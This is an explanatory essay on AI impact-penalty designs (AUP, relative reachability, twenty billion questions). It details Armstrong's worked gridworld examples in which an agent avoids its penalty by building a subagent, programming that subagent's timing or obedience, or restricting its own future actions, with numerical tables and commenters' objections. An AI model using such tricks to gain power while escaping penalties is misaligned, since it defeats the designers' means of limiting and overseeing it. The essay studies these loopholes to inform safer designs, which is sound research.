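The car on a winding road is a harder case than he allowed for. Doing nothing at a bend wrecks the car, so the gap in ability between steering and doing nothing is nearly the agent's whole ability, and the agent is penalized by about $\lambda$ at every bend for staying on the road. The old formula would give a larger penalty because it would divide by almost 0, but the new one still penalizes ordinary driving. A random turn of the wheel is no better as a baseline. A random baseline can also penalize the agent for standing still,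 which the stepwise baseline was designed to avoid. If the randomly chosen action would knock over a shelf of tools, standing still leaves the agent more capable than the baseline does, so the agent is penalized.

Even with a harmless no-op, the new denominator gives the agent a reason to keep its measured ability from changing. Suppose a delivery robot's route takes 100 steps, each of which improves its position slightly. The robot faces up to 100 penalties of about $\lambda$, so it would gain by incurring one early for an action that held its ability fixed for the rest of the route, regardless of the effect on people around it. Turner thought there were plenty of ways to smooth out small fluctuations and saw no clear reason why an agent would pick a drastic one. He still listed the incentives to minimize fluctuations and to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main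 remaining problems.

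## A subagent built under the stepwise inaction baseline

An agent that does better by keeping its own measured abilities constant has a reason to let another machine, called a subagent, do the work. The penalty does not count the subagent as the agent, so the subagent's abilities affect the penalty only when they help or hinder the agent. Stuart Armstrong designed a small gridworld to show how much an agent can gain from this, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

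### The red button and the blue button

The agent can move one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can also do nothing, speak, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Beside it are three parts that it can assemble into a second robot with the same abilities. A blue button in the east gives a task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. A red button gives an auxiliary reward in the same way. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot lingering near the red button has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

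Without a subagent, the best way to collect the red reward is to walk straight to the button. From a distance of $d$ turns, the attainable utility is $V_R = \gamma^{d}$. The agent starts eight turns away. Armstrong does not specify a value for $\gamma$, but if $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting value is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

Two routes lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine turns and passes right next to the red button, then goes through a door that robots can use only eastwards. The other takes 28 turns along a winding corridor and stays at least eight turns from the red button.

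The penalty is the absolute difference between the red value after the agent's action and the red value after a no-op, with no scaling term. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so a no-op leaves the red value unchanged, and the agent incurs a penalty whenever a step changes its distance from the red button. The first step along the short route raises the value from 0.43 to 0.48, for a penalty of about 0.05. Going through the door incurs a much larger penalty, because the agent can then return to the red button only by the whole winding corridor. If the door is two turns from the red button, the value drops from 0.81 to 0.02, for a penalty of about 0.79.

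### Building without a penalty

The agent can avoid all of these penalties by staying at its starting square and building. It first assembles the second robot without its legs. Throughout this work, the agent could still walk to the red button in eight turns, so the red value is 0.43 whether it fits a part or does nothing, and the penalty is 0.

Next, the agent programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever the agent wants after that. This doesn't change the red value either. The agent then attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Without the two idle turns, the subagent might reach a nearby red button before the agent could, which would raise the red value. Armstrong checks the case of a button diagonally next to the agent. The agent needs two turns to reach it, and the subagent can't get there sooner, since it needs at least one turn to be finished and another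 to move.

Two idle turns are enough for a button that close. If the button is eight turns away, the subagent could block the corridor or reach the button first during the last six turns of the agent's hypothetical walk. In Armstrong's general version, the subagent therefore responds to what the agent does. If the agent heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the red value unchanged. Once the agent is clearly doing something else, the subagent can do as it likes.

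A commenter thought this might be circular, since the subagent's behavior depends on which action is best for the red reward, and the best action depends on the subagent. Armstrong replied that the agent wrote the subagent's program and knows how it will react. The agent only needs to program the subagent to get out of the way if the agent starts moving. Heading for the red button is then always the best policy for the red reward, so standing still shows that the agent isn't pursuing that reward.

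After switching on the subagent, the agent does nothing for the rest of the episode, which is also what the stepwise baseline $s'_t$ assumes about its last turn:

$$a_{t-1} = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(s_t;\, s'_t) = 0$$

The distance is 0 for any measure $d$, because the two states are identical. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post by Armstrong, points out that this includes measures that don't refer to the agent's abilities. This holds exactly only in a deterministic world. In a random one, the penalty also includes chance differences between the real state and the baseline, as it would without a subagent.

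In Armstrong's world, the subagent walks to the blue button in both the real state and the baseline, just as the hungry human eats the sushi in both. The penalty treats the walk as something that would have happened anyway.

### Which agents find the plan

Suppose building takes six turns. With two idle turns and nine turns of walking, the subagent presses the blue button on turn 17. The table compares this plan with the agent's other plans at $\gamma = 0.9$, discounting both the reward and the penalties to the start.

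| Plan | Turns | Reward | Penalties | Net at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Net at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk the short route | 9 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| walk the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| build a subagent | 17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| do nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that looks 10 turns ahead finds only the short route. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it walks to the blue button and incurs the penalties. A planner that looks 17 turns ahead in the same world builds the subagent and incurs none.

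A higher penalty weight makes the difference larger. Below $\lambda \approx 0.34$ both planners walk, because the short route is quicker and the penalties are small. Above $\lambda \approx 0.6$ the weaker planner stays where it is, as a cautious designer would expect, but the stronger one still gets the blue button pressed. A designer who tested only the weaker planner would conclude that the penalty works.

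Besides enough planning depth, the agent needs a world model that includes the fact that the parts make a robot, and it needs to be able to write a program for that robot. A commenter on Armstrong's first version of the example noted that this implicitly enlarges the agent's set of actions, and Armstrong agreed that the point was worth saying explicitly.

Another reader objected that AUP is supposed to stop an agent from gaining power, whereas Armstrong's agent starts out with the power to build a subagent. The reply was that any capable agent starts with a lot of potential power, meaning whatever it could get by following its best plan. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from turning this into actual power, and in Armstrong's example the agent does so without a penalty.

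With many auxiliary goals, building a subagent may be harder to hide from the penalty. Flo, a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that an agent's attainable utility might depend mostly on the subagents it could still build. If a machine for a single goal is easier to build than a general one, using the parts for a general subagent could lower the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal and bring a high penalty. Armstrong answered that the subagent shares the agent's aim, including keeping the agent's penalty low, so it can empower or weaken the agent afterwards. This doesn't address any penalty the agent incurs at the moment it uses the parts. Armstrong gives a similar caveat in a footnote to his post, saying that the subagent will have to compensate the agent for the resources used to build it.

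### What rollouts change

The subagent's walk is a delayed effect of switching it on, the kind of effect inaction rollouts are meant to detect. Whether they detect the walk depends on what the simulated agent does during the rollout. Armstrong considers rollouts in which the simulated agent follows some policy $\pi_0$, which need not be inaction.

If $\pi_0$ differs from what the agent will really do, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to get the red reward only while the agent follows $\pi_0$. The agent follows $\pi_0$ in both simulated futures, so the subagent preserves that ability in both, and the penalty for building it is 0. In the real world the agent stands still, so the subagent is unrestricted from the first turn on which $\pi_0$ would have moved.

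This is a problem for one proposed remedy for the car on the winding road. A designer might keep the no-op as the comparison for each action but have the rollouts follow the road, so the simulated car doesn't crash. A subagent could then tell the simulation from reality by checking whether the agent is steering.

If $\pi_0$ is inaction itself, the subagent can't tell the two apart, because the agent does nothing in both. An early draft of Armstrong's post seems to have had the agent spin on the spot as a signal. A commenter pointed out that spinning would incur the penalty, since the subagent would go everywhere in the rollout after a spin but not in the rollout after a no-op. Armstrong corrected the post and thanked a reader called Gurkenglas for finding the flaw.

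Inaction rollouts therefore include everything the subagent will do while the agent stands still. The agent incurs one penalty, when it creates the subagent, based on comparing a future with the subagent to one without it. From then on, the stepwise baseline works like an inaction baseline that starts at the moment of creation. The same happens if the rollouts follow the agent's actual policy, as Lindner and colleagues proposed for the jumping agent, because that policy is now to do nothing. Armstrong concluded that designers should use the same policy for the comparison and the rollouts. The subagent then has to respect some restrictions, though weaker ones than the agent's.

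A commenter suggested a different repair, comparing the current state with the previous state instead of with the result of a no-op, so the agent could no longer cancel the penalty by standing still. Armstrong replied that this would distort the comparison for rewards that vary with time and would not prevent the agent from creating a subagent. In his gridworld, the subagent can walk past the red button without changing the red value, because the agent is still eight turns away from the button.

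### Making creation expensive

In Armstrong's first version of the world, a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, a power it gains by stepping on one of several glowing squares. Replying to him in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna saw little point in studying the stepwise baseline without rollouts, because it misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent. With rollouts, she thought the example depended on two features of the auxiliary reward: only the agent itself could earn the red reward, and the subagent never went to the red button. If the reward counted any robot and the subagent pressed the button, the rollout would include this and the agent would be penalized for creating the subagent.

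The two-button world lacks the first of these features, since any robot can earn the red reward there. The subagent still avoids the penalty because it goes only to the blue button.

Krakovna concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, which limits the problem. The designer can also choose rewards that a subagent will always trigger. Her example was a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent was created. The world stays in that state if the agent does nothing, but if it creates a subagent, the rollout contains a different state at least once, so the agent incurs a penalty.

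Armstrong, commenting on the same post, thought such a reward would require a general definition of a subagent, which he suspected was impossible. Krakovna disagreed, because the designer only has to identify the starting state and doesn't have to tell the other states apart.

His other answer was that the penalty for creating the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the agent's alternatives. Creating a subagent will never incur a smaller penalty than doing nothing forever, but designers want the agent to act, so they will set the penalty weight low enough to allow some useful plan. The subagent has very fine control over the auxiliary rewards, and the agent's later penalties are all 0. Creating a subagent may therefore incur a smaller total penalty than any safe and useful plan.

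Krakovna's example reward illustrates his point. Suppose it pays 1 for every step outside the starting state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The attainable utility is 9 in the starting state, since the agent can leave it on the next turn, and 10 anywhere else. Creating a subagent changes the value by 1, and so does moving a chair. The reward adds the same penalty to almost any plan that changes the world, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer those plans to building a subagent.

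Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters. She said she had only wanted to show that creating a subagent doesn't avoid penalties altogether, and that the rollouts would reflect whatever the subagent did in the world. She added that the comparison favors the subagent in the case of the car on the winding road, because an inaction baseline does not penalize the steering at every bend.

Suppose a trip has 20 bends, each with the penalty of 1.0 from the earlier car example, and earns a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, the agent drives only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5. If it builds a subagent to drive instead, the rollouts compare a car on the road with a wreck and give a penalty of 1.0 for creating the subagent, and the bends add no further penalty. The agent then gets a net gain at any $\lambda$ below 10. The penalty in the car example averages over goals worth between 0 and 1, so the penalty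 for creating the subagent cannot exceed 1.0, whatever else the subagent does on the way. Krakovna called the repeated penalties a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

### Finishing one turn late

Turner expected his own-reward version of AUP to rule out such tricks, and asked why the agent would then build a subagent at all.

Armstrong replied with an argument that Ofer had first raised. It applies to Turner's rescaled formula, which divides the increase in $V_R$ by what the agent loses by waiting. Suppose the agent can build a subagent in $N$ turns, and doing so is close to the best plan for $R$. The agent first programs the subagent with a rule that depends on when construction finishes. If the agent finishes in $N$ turns, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then maximizes $R$. If the agent finishes in $N+1$ turns, the subagent maximizes $R$ immediately.

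With $N = 6$ and a walk of nine turns to the blue button, an agent that keeps building finishes on turn 6, both robots lose a turn, and the subagent presses the button on turn 16. If the agent pauses once, it finishes on turn 7, and the subagent still presses the button on turn 16. Both futures are worth $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$, so building never increases $V_R$ compared with a pause, and the numerator of the penalty is 0 on every turn of building. Once the subagent is built, the agent does nothing, and the penalty stays at 0.

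Without the rule, the subagent would press the button on turn 15, for a value of 0.206. If building is the agent's best plan, each turn of building would carry a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma \approx 1.11\lambda$, or about $6.7\lambda$ over six turns. The rule removes this penalty but takes one turn, which reduces the reward by a tenth.

The argument requires another plan that is slightly better than building once the program is fixed. If building were exactly the best plan, pausing would be just as good, the denominator would also be 0, and Turner's rule for that case would have the agent do nothing. A slightly better plan makes the denominator small but positive. If that plan is worth 0.187, the denominator is only about 0.002, so the penalty is again very sensitive to estimation errors. An agent using this trick has to predict the two futures very accurately, which again favors the more capable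 agent.

Turner did not dispute the argument. He observed that after he had closed the loopholes in the auxiliary reward, the next weak point was how the formula measures inaction, and he thought further design changes might fix that too. He wrote that people had often told him some problem doomed AUP, and each had turned out to be a design choice he could change. Citing Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of the next outcome from the record of earlier ones, he said he would be surprised if this problem were the exception. He took its survival through all his other improvements as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix.

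Armstrong later added that the subagent was only a particularly clear case of an agent restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether there was a design that gave the agent no incentive to restrict itself.

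## A subagent built under the inaction baseline

Under the stepwise baseline, Armstrong's agent avoided the penalty by standing still, because the baseline then matched the real world whatever the subagent did. The inaction baseline prevents this. In his static gridworld, this baseline is the starting state throughout the episode. That state is eight turns from the red button, so the agent's value for the red reward there is 0.43 (again with $\gamma = 0.9$). On every later turn, the penalty compares the agent's current value with 0.43, whether or not the agent has just moved.

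The comparison still covers only what this agent could attain, so a subagent affects the penalty only by changing that. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong found that the consequences differ for penalties on gains and penalties on losses.

### Penalties on gains

Suppose the penalty counts only increases above the baseline. For an agent $d$ turns from the red button it is

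$$\max\big(\gamma^{d} - \gamma^{8},\, 0\big),$$

so the agent incurs nothing as long as it stays at least eight turns away. If $\lambda$ is high, it has to take the 28-turn winding corridor to the blue button. A subagent can take the nine-turn route past the red button, and this is quicker overall if building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The subagent's walk adds no penalty because the penalty is calculated from the agent's attainable utility, not the subagent's. The agent is still at its starting square, eight turns from the red button, so its attainable utility is 0.43. When the subagent stands next to the button, its attainable utility is 0.9 because it could step onto the button in one move.

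To try to fix this by adding the subagent's value to the penalty, the designer would have to define in advance what a subagent is and what it could have done. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have attained by deciding to turn south, and a robot programmed only to walk straight ahead is hardly different.

The agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red reward in one turn, so the agent's own value would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. An obedient subagent therefore has to take the winding corridor, just like the agent. The agent also has to write the program early and make it hard to change, because being able to reprogram an almost finished robot can count as extra ability.

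Armstrong then removed the one-way door next to the blue button. The end of the winding corridor is now fewer than eight turns from the red button, so the agent incurs penalties on every route to the blue button. The subagent can still get there without incurring any penalties, so building it is strictly better for the agent than walking there itself.

The subagent is still somewhat restricted. If the red button lies in the corridor, so that any robot passing through has to step on it, the agent could collect the red reward just by waiting for the subagent to arrive. The agent's value then climbs from $0.9^7$ to 1 as the subagent approaches, and the penalties add up to about 2.25 before discounting. At a high $\lambda$ the subagent has to go the long way round. It may still pass right beside the red button, because it only has to avoid getting the red reward. The agent may not, because that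 would let it get the reward sooner than before.

Armstrong made the difference clearer with a red reward that is given only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk onto the button, wait one extra turn and leave, and nobody collects the reward. The agent can't cross this way without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would pursue the red reward and so would not wait the extra turn.

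How much protection the weaker restriction gives depends on the auxiliary goals. In the teleporter world of Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the agent stays away from the glowing squares, but its subagent walks onto one and teleports to the blue button. No robot ever lands on the red button, so the restriction is never broken. Armstrong argued that a subagent could become very powerful without raising any of the auxiliary goals, and could then take control of them all, unless the designer picks goals that respond to any large expansion.

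### Penalties on losses

For a penalty that counts only decreases, Armstrong moved the red button so that the agent starts 15 turns away, with a value of $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$. The agent can still build a robot from spare parts and send it to the blue button while waiting at its starting square. The penalty is 0 because the agent's own ability is intact, and in this case the agent has in fact lost nothing.

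The harder case is a robot without legs. To make it walk, the agent has to give it its own legs, and then the agent can no longer reach the red button. If the subagent isn't under the agent's control and doesn't go to the red button within 15 turns, the agent's value falls below 0.21 and it incurs a penalty. If the subagent does go there in time, the agent's value rises at first, which incurs no penalty. But the red button gives its reward only once. After that the agent's value is 0, while the button is still unused in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty of 0.21 on every remaining turn. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these penalties total 2.06 if they start at the handover, and about 0.4 if the subagent waits until the last moment to press the button. The blue reward is at most 1 before discounting.

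An obedient subagent avoids this problem. An agent without legs keeps its ability to press the red button as long as the subagent stays close enough to press it on command. The agent can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one. The agent therefore benefits from keeping control of the subagent, whereas a penalty on gains in ability gives it a reason to give up control.

A short argument of Armstrong's shows that the pattern is general. Let $V^{A}(s)$ be the highest value the agent can get for some auxiliary goal when the subagent responds as its program dictates, and let $V^{A+S}(s)$ be the highest value when both robots pursue the goal as well as they can. The pair can always do at least as well as the agent with a preprogrammed partner, so $V^{A+S}(s) \ge V^{A}(s)$. With $s'$ for the baseline state, it follows that

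$$\max\big(V(s') - V^{A+S}(s),\,0\big) \;\le\; \max\big(V(s') - V^{A}(s),\,0\big)$$

$$\max\big(V^{A+S}(s) - V(s'),\,0\big) \;\ge\; \max\big(V^{A}(s) - V(s'),\,0\big)$$

The top line shows that the pair never loses more ability than the penalty measures, so an agent that keeps its measured loss small also keeps the pair's loss small. The bottom line gives no such limit on gains. With an uncontrolled subagent next to the red button, the pair has gained 0.47 and the penalty is 0. The penalty still limits how much of the red reward the two robots actually collect, because their behavior is one of the options counted in $V^{A}(s)$.

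The guarantee on losses covers only the two machines. In the ten-state room, for example, a robot could cut its RR penalty for breaking the vase from 0.09 to 0.005 by building an obedient helper that can mend it in one step instead of 20, without making the vase's owner any better off.

### Penalties on both

AUP penalizes the absolute difference, which is the sum of the two one-sided penalties. If the agent builds a robot from spare parts and stays at its starting square, its value remains exactly 0.43 and it incurs neither penalty. If building the robot reduces the agent's own ability, the agent needs a subtler arrangement to avoid both. Suppose the agent was eight turns from the red button and the subagent now has the only pair of legs. The subagent must stay within eight squares of the button and go there on command, so that the agent's value doesn't fall below 0.43. It must also take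 the full eight turns to get there, so that the value doesn't rise above 0.43.

Armstrong compared this to a reward for the amount of cash in his pocket. He could spend the cash to keep the amount low, and carry a bank card so that he could always withdraw more.

In the teleporter world, a penalty on gains alone lets the subagent take the agent apart, since a dismantled agent can't gain ability. If the penalty covers both gains and losses, the subagent can first commit to taking the agent to the red button, after a fixed delay, if the agent ever asks. It can then take the agent apart without changing the agent's measured ability, even though the agent never asks.

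In Armstrong's general version, the agent can only do nothing or ask the subagent to pursue one of the auxiliary goals. While the agent does nothing, no auxiliary goal's value may exceed the baseline. When the agent asks the subagent to pursue a goal, the subagent must be powerful enough to at least match the baseline value, and it can then help just enough to match it. For example, if full help would give the agent a value of 0.9 and obstruction a value of 0, helping with a probability of 0.48 gives about 0.43. At the extreme, the subagent is a machine with the original agent shut inside it, programmed to obey the agent only in circumstances that will never arise. Armstrong described the result as the same agent with fewer restrictions.

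### Armstrong's verdicts

He summarized the cases for RR, AUP and twenty billion questions, an older measure of his that penalizes changes in a long list of facts about the world, no matter who causes the changes. The table combines his verdicts.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralize the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
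| twenty billion questions | yes | yes | no |
| RR | yes | yes | no |
| AUP | probably | yes | mostly |

Building a subagent changes few of the facts on the list and makes few states unreachable, so neither twenty billion questions nor RR prevents it. AUP might, because a new subagent usually increases the agent's power, so the agent has to find a way to build one without gaining power.

Armstrong thought his results undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of RR, because a subagent mostly defeats AUP's aim of limiting an agent's power but doesn't interfere with RR's aim of keeping enough states within reach. He acknowledged that the results technically depend on whether the penalty counts gains or losses, not on what it measures. The two choices are independent, and *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares losses-only and absolute versions. By Armstrong's argument,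 a losses-only AUP would work as well as RR does when the agent builds a subagent, and an RR that also counted gains would have AUP's weakness.

A designer can't just drop the penalty on gains, however, because agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch in the gridworld tests. In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner said impact measures have two purposes, stopping catastrophic power-seeking and reducing side effects. He thought that for a superhuman agent, reducing side effects was hopeless without stopping power-seeking. Armstrong's subagents defeat the half of the penalty that is meant to stop power-seeking, the purpose Turner cared about most.

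Armstrong was nonetheless surprised that half of AUP held up, since he hadn't expected a restriction against losing power to be so hard to get around. He hoped AUP could be made to work for superintelligent agents but expected it couldn't, and said he couldn't turn this feeling into a formal argument.

### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong's general point is that such a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. In the button world, the agent could make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button to the blue one, and its value would never rise because it couldn't step onto the red button from any point on the way. He mentioned Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could sail past the sirens.

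The restriction has to be one the agent cannot quickly undo. If the agent is one step from the red button and can free itself in one turn, its value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the penalty on gains is 0.38. A permanent restriction removes this penalty but lowers the value to 0, which adds a penalty of 0.43 on every turn if losses also count. A lock that opens after seven turns would work better, because the agent would then need eight turns to reach the button and its value would be 0.43, the same as the baseline. The agent would have to keep adjusting the delay as it walked. Armstrong used subagents in his examples because they allow this kind of fine adjustment. Turner's monitoring machine, which held the robot to its original chances of survival, was a restriction of the same kind.

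### How capable the agent has to be

Armstrong expected critics to focus on the building stage, where the agent has to build the subagent without incurring a large penalty. His evidence consists of examples he constructed, in worlds simple enough to draw. He knew of no proof that the trick is impossible in general, and inferred that a superintelligent agent would probably find a way.

More auxiliary goals make the subagent's task harder. With thirty goals, as in Turner's gridworlds, the subagent has to keep the agent from doing better on any of them than the agent could have done alone, and it needs a suitable response for each goal the agent might switch to. But if it can see which goal the agent is pursuing, it only needs the right response to that one. Armstrong added that a more intelligent agent has many more actions to choose from, that the subagent is intelligent too, and that the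 penalty doesn't have to be exactly 0.

The button world gives a rough idea of how precise the subagent's program must be. In the earlier comparison, with six turns of building, the subagent's plan earned 0.17 and the winding corridor 0.05, a difference of about 0.11. If the program is slightly off, so that the agent's value is above the baseline by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on every turn from the sixth onward, the discounted penalties total about $5.3\lambda\varepsilon$. At $\lambda = 1$ the subagent is still the better plan if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.02, or 5% of the baseline value. At $\lambda = 10$ the limit falls to 0.5%. Raising the penalty weight therefore doesn't deter an agent that can build a precise enough subagent. In a world that changes by itself, the agent also has to track a moving baseline, which Armstrong thought could make the subagent either easier or harder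 to build.

A better world model can also increase the agent's penalty. If the agent doesn't realize that it could order its subagent south, it estimates its value at 0.43 and incurs no penalty for an obedient subagent next to the red button. Once it learns that the subagent would obey, the estimate rises to 0.9 and the penalty to 0.47. The more accurate estimate therefore gives the agent a reason to build subagents that don't obey it, which a designer wouldn't want.

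The subagent also has to recognize what the agent is doing. Armstrong further suggested to the commenter who had found this circular that the agent could let the subagent read its mind. The commenter replied that the usual mathematics treats an agent's mind as separate from its environment, so nobody can yet reason formally about a subagent that reads it, but that some version of the idea probably works anyway.

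### Who answers for the subagent

Another commenter thought the loophole came from the penalty's inability to tell a subagent from a human. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and people have elaborate conventions for deciding it. The commenter doubted that a compact formula with no knowledge of the environment could work in complicated settings without similar conventions. Deleting the no-op term from the penalty would close the loophole, but the agent would then have a reason to stop nearby people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. Someone else replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

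In the comments on Vika's post, the researcher Koen Holtman argued with Turner about a related question. Holtman regards control over another agent as a form of power, because it gives indirect power over whatever that agent controls. He expected that understanding power-seeking would take a model with at least two players, even if no part of that model ended up in the agent's reward function. Turner thought the simplest workable design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. An uncontrolled subagent is a problem for both positions. Because the agent doesn't control it, the subagent gives the agent no power in Holtman's sense, and Turner's design would permit it.

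### Software agents that start other agents

Language-model agents now routinely start other agents. The developer Simon Willison describes a subagent as a separate agent that begins with an empty context, solves one problem and returns the answer to its parent. In October 2025, the coding tool Claude Code used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, for a subagent that explores a codebase. Ball (2025), in *Agents for the Agent*, describes the subagents in Amp, another coding tool, as another kind of tool the main agent can choose to use. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, considers subagents useful mainly because they keep material out of the parent's limited context, and less because of their speed.

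These subagents mostly remain under their parents' control. In Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, a guide for programmers, the parent manages its subagents' access and lifecycle and can abort or delete them. *Changes to Subagents* (Willison, 2026) describes an example in which the parent pauses while its subagent works, much as Armstrong's agent does, but Armstrong's agent can no longer call its subagent back. If a parent can direct its subagents, a penalty on gains would count their abilities as the parent's own, provided that the estimates include what the parent could order them to do.

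The gridworld and SafeLife experiments described above don't test this. Their agents could move around and change objects or cells, but had no action for starting another agent.

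## Measures that do not use the agent's own abilities

Armstrong's subagents avoid penalties because RR and AUP measure only what the agent itself could do. A non-indexical measure compares the world as it is with the world as it would have been, without using the agent's abilities and regardless of who caused the difference.

### Twenty billion questions

The best-known example is in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), where the baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they would send the start signal through a noisy wire that has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ means the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ means it fails.

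The AI can't compare complete worlds. Each one either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is 0 on one side of the comparison. The designer therefore draws up a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on the whole list count as the same world. With $V_w$ for the values in world $w$, the penalty is

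$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a list of millions or billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which differs as soon as the AI runs, but it can include the whole county's. The variables can be roughly defined. For example, a stock exchange figure could be the signal on a particular wire, and if the exchange closed, the noise on that wire could still be compared.

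This formula has a maximum of 1, although they wanted a penalty without an upper limit. If the AI predicts every variable with near certainty, changing one of them moves almost all the probability from one list of values to another, so $R$ is close to 1. Changing every other variable as well hardly raises it. They mention that softer versions could work. Naiff and Goel describe a version that compares the variables themselves, and a sum of such differences grows with each further change.

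Under this kind of measure with the inaction baseline, an agent gains nothing by building a subagent, as Armstrong argued in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Suppose the list of variables for his two-button world records whether anyone has pressed the blue button and where the agent and the three robot parts are. An agent that walks to the button and presses it changes two variables, the button and its own position, while an agent that builds a subagent to press it changes four, the button and the positions of the three parts. The same holds if the agent persuades a person to press the button, which Naiff and Goel think would work against indexical measures.

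The measure does not penalize power that the agent holds without using. For example, an agent could avoid the penalty after taking control of a power grid by leaving every light as it was. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and then set the variables to any values. They want the penalty to stop the AI before it gets that far.

### From three variables to three hundred

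The penalty still depends on how well the agent predicts, because the agent has to predict the world both with and without its action. Suppose a bakery's robot buys ten bags of flour from a village shop, and the penalty uses a list of 1,000 variables, each measured in units of its usual daily variation. The penalty adds up the differences between the variables' expected values with and without the purchase.

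A simple world model predicts changes of 0.5 in three variables: the shop's stock, the bakery's stock and the bakery's bank balance. The impact is therefore 1.5. A better model also predicts changes of 0.02 in each of 297 other variables, which describe things like the mill's orders, the delivery vans and the prices in nearby shops, so the impact is $1.5 + 5.94 = 7.44$. If the purchase earns a reward of 10 and $\lambda = 2$, the robot with the simple model faces a penalty of 3 and buys the flour, but the robot with the better model faces a penalty of about 15 and doesn't buy it.

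A designer can prevent this increase in several ways, and each of them lets some other harm through.

| How the penalty treats the changes | 3 variables predicted | 300 variables predicted | Harm that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds them all up | 1.5 | 7.44 | none on the list |
| ignores changes below 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.5 | all 1,000 variables moving by 0.04 |
| takes the largest change | 0.5 | 0.5 | any number of other changes up to 0.5 |
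| merges the 297 into three averages | 1.5 | 1.56 at most | one shop out of 99 losing its whole trade |

A threshold above 0.04 ignores an action that moves every variable by 0.04, even though these changes add up to 40 under the plain sum, more than five times the impact of the flour. Averaging over many variables makes local damage count for less, much as a large number of states shrinks the RR penalty. Sorting each variable into broad bins works like a threshold, except that a tiny change can push a value into the next bin, and an agent with a precise model can predict when this will happen.

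Better prediction can also lower the measured impact. The model may learn that a weekly delivery refills the shop, or that another supplier has flour to spare. But Armstrong and Levinstein note that their approach is easier with an AI that predicts poorly, because the probabilities with and without the AI are then closer together. They also worry that an AI that predicts extremely well might find no useful action with a low impact. People might report and discuss the mere fact that it had acted, which might affect economic policy and later AI development, and the AI could predict all this.

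### Butterfly effects that become predictable

Armstrong and Levinstein, like Naiff and Goel, conclude that only an action's predictable effects should count as impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider the breakfast high impact, since almost anything could have swung such an election. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born.

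The order of the calculation therefore matters, as Armstrong explained in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The AI should estimate each outcome's probability with and without its action, and only then subtract. Suppose it knows that its action will move a hurricane but has no idea where. Each region then has the same probability of a hurricane in both estimates, so the difference is 0. If the AI estimated the difference directly, it would get a large one.

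Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that this was enough. He imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question with "yes", which makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel the impact of its answer, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Paul Christiano replied that the AI would not know about the hurricane. He suggested treating the hurricane as if it depended on whether an odd or even number of chance events occur, including the sneeze. Suppose there are 100 other events and the AI can predict each with 90% confidence. Knowing about the sneeze then changes the hurricane's probability by $0.8^{100}$, or about 0.0000000002. At 99.9% confidence, the change is $0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$. Christiano considered such near-perfect knowledge outlandish for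 any real chaotic system, and he is probably right about the weather.

The commenter wedrifid answered with a chain of effects that doesn't rely on chaos. The "yes" amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. A very capable AI might foresee this. It might also expect a refusal to answer to have an even larger effect, because the refusal would show people that the answer matters. Yudkowsky agreed that one such predictable case was enough to defeat the proposal.

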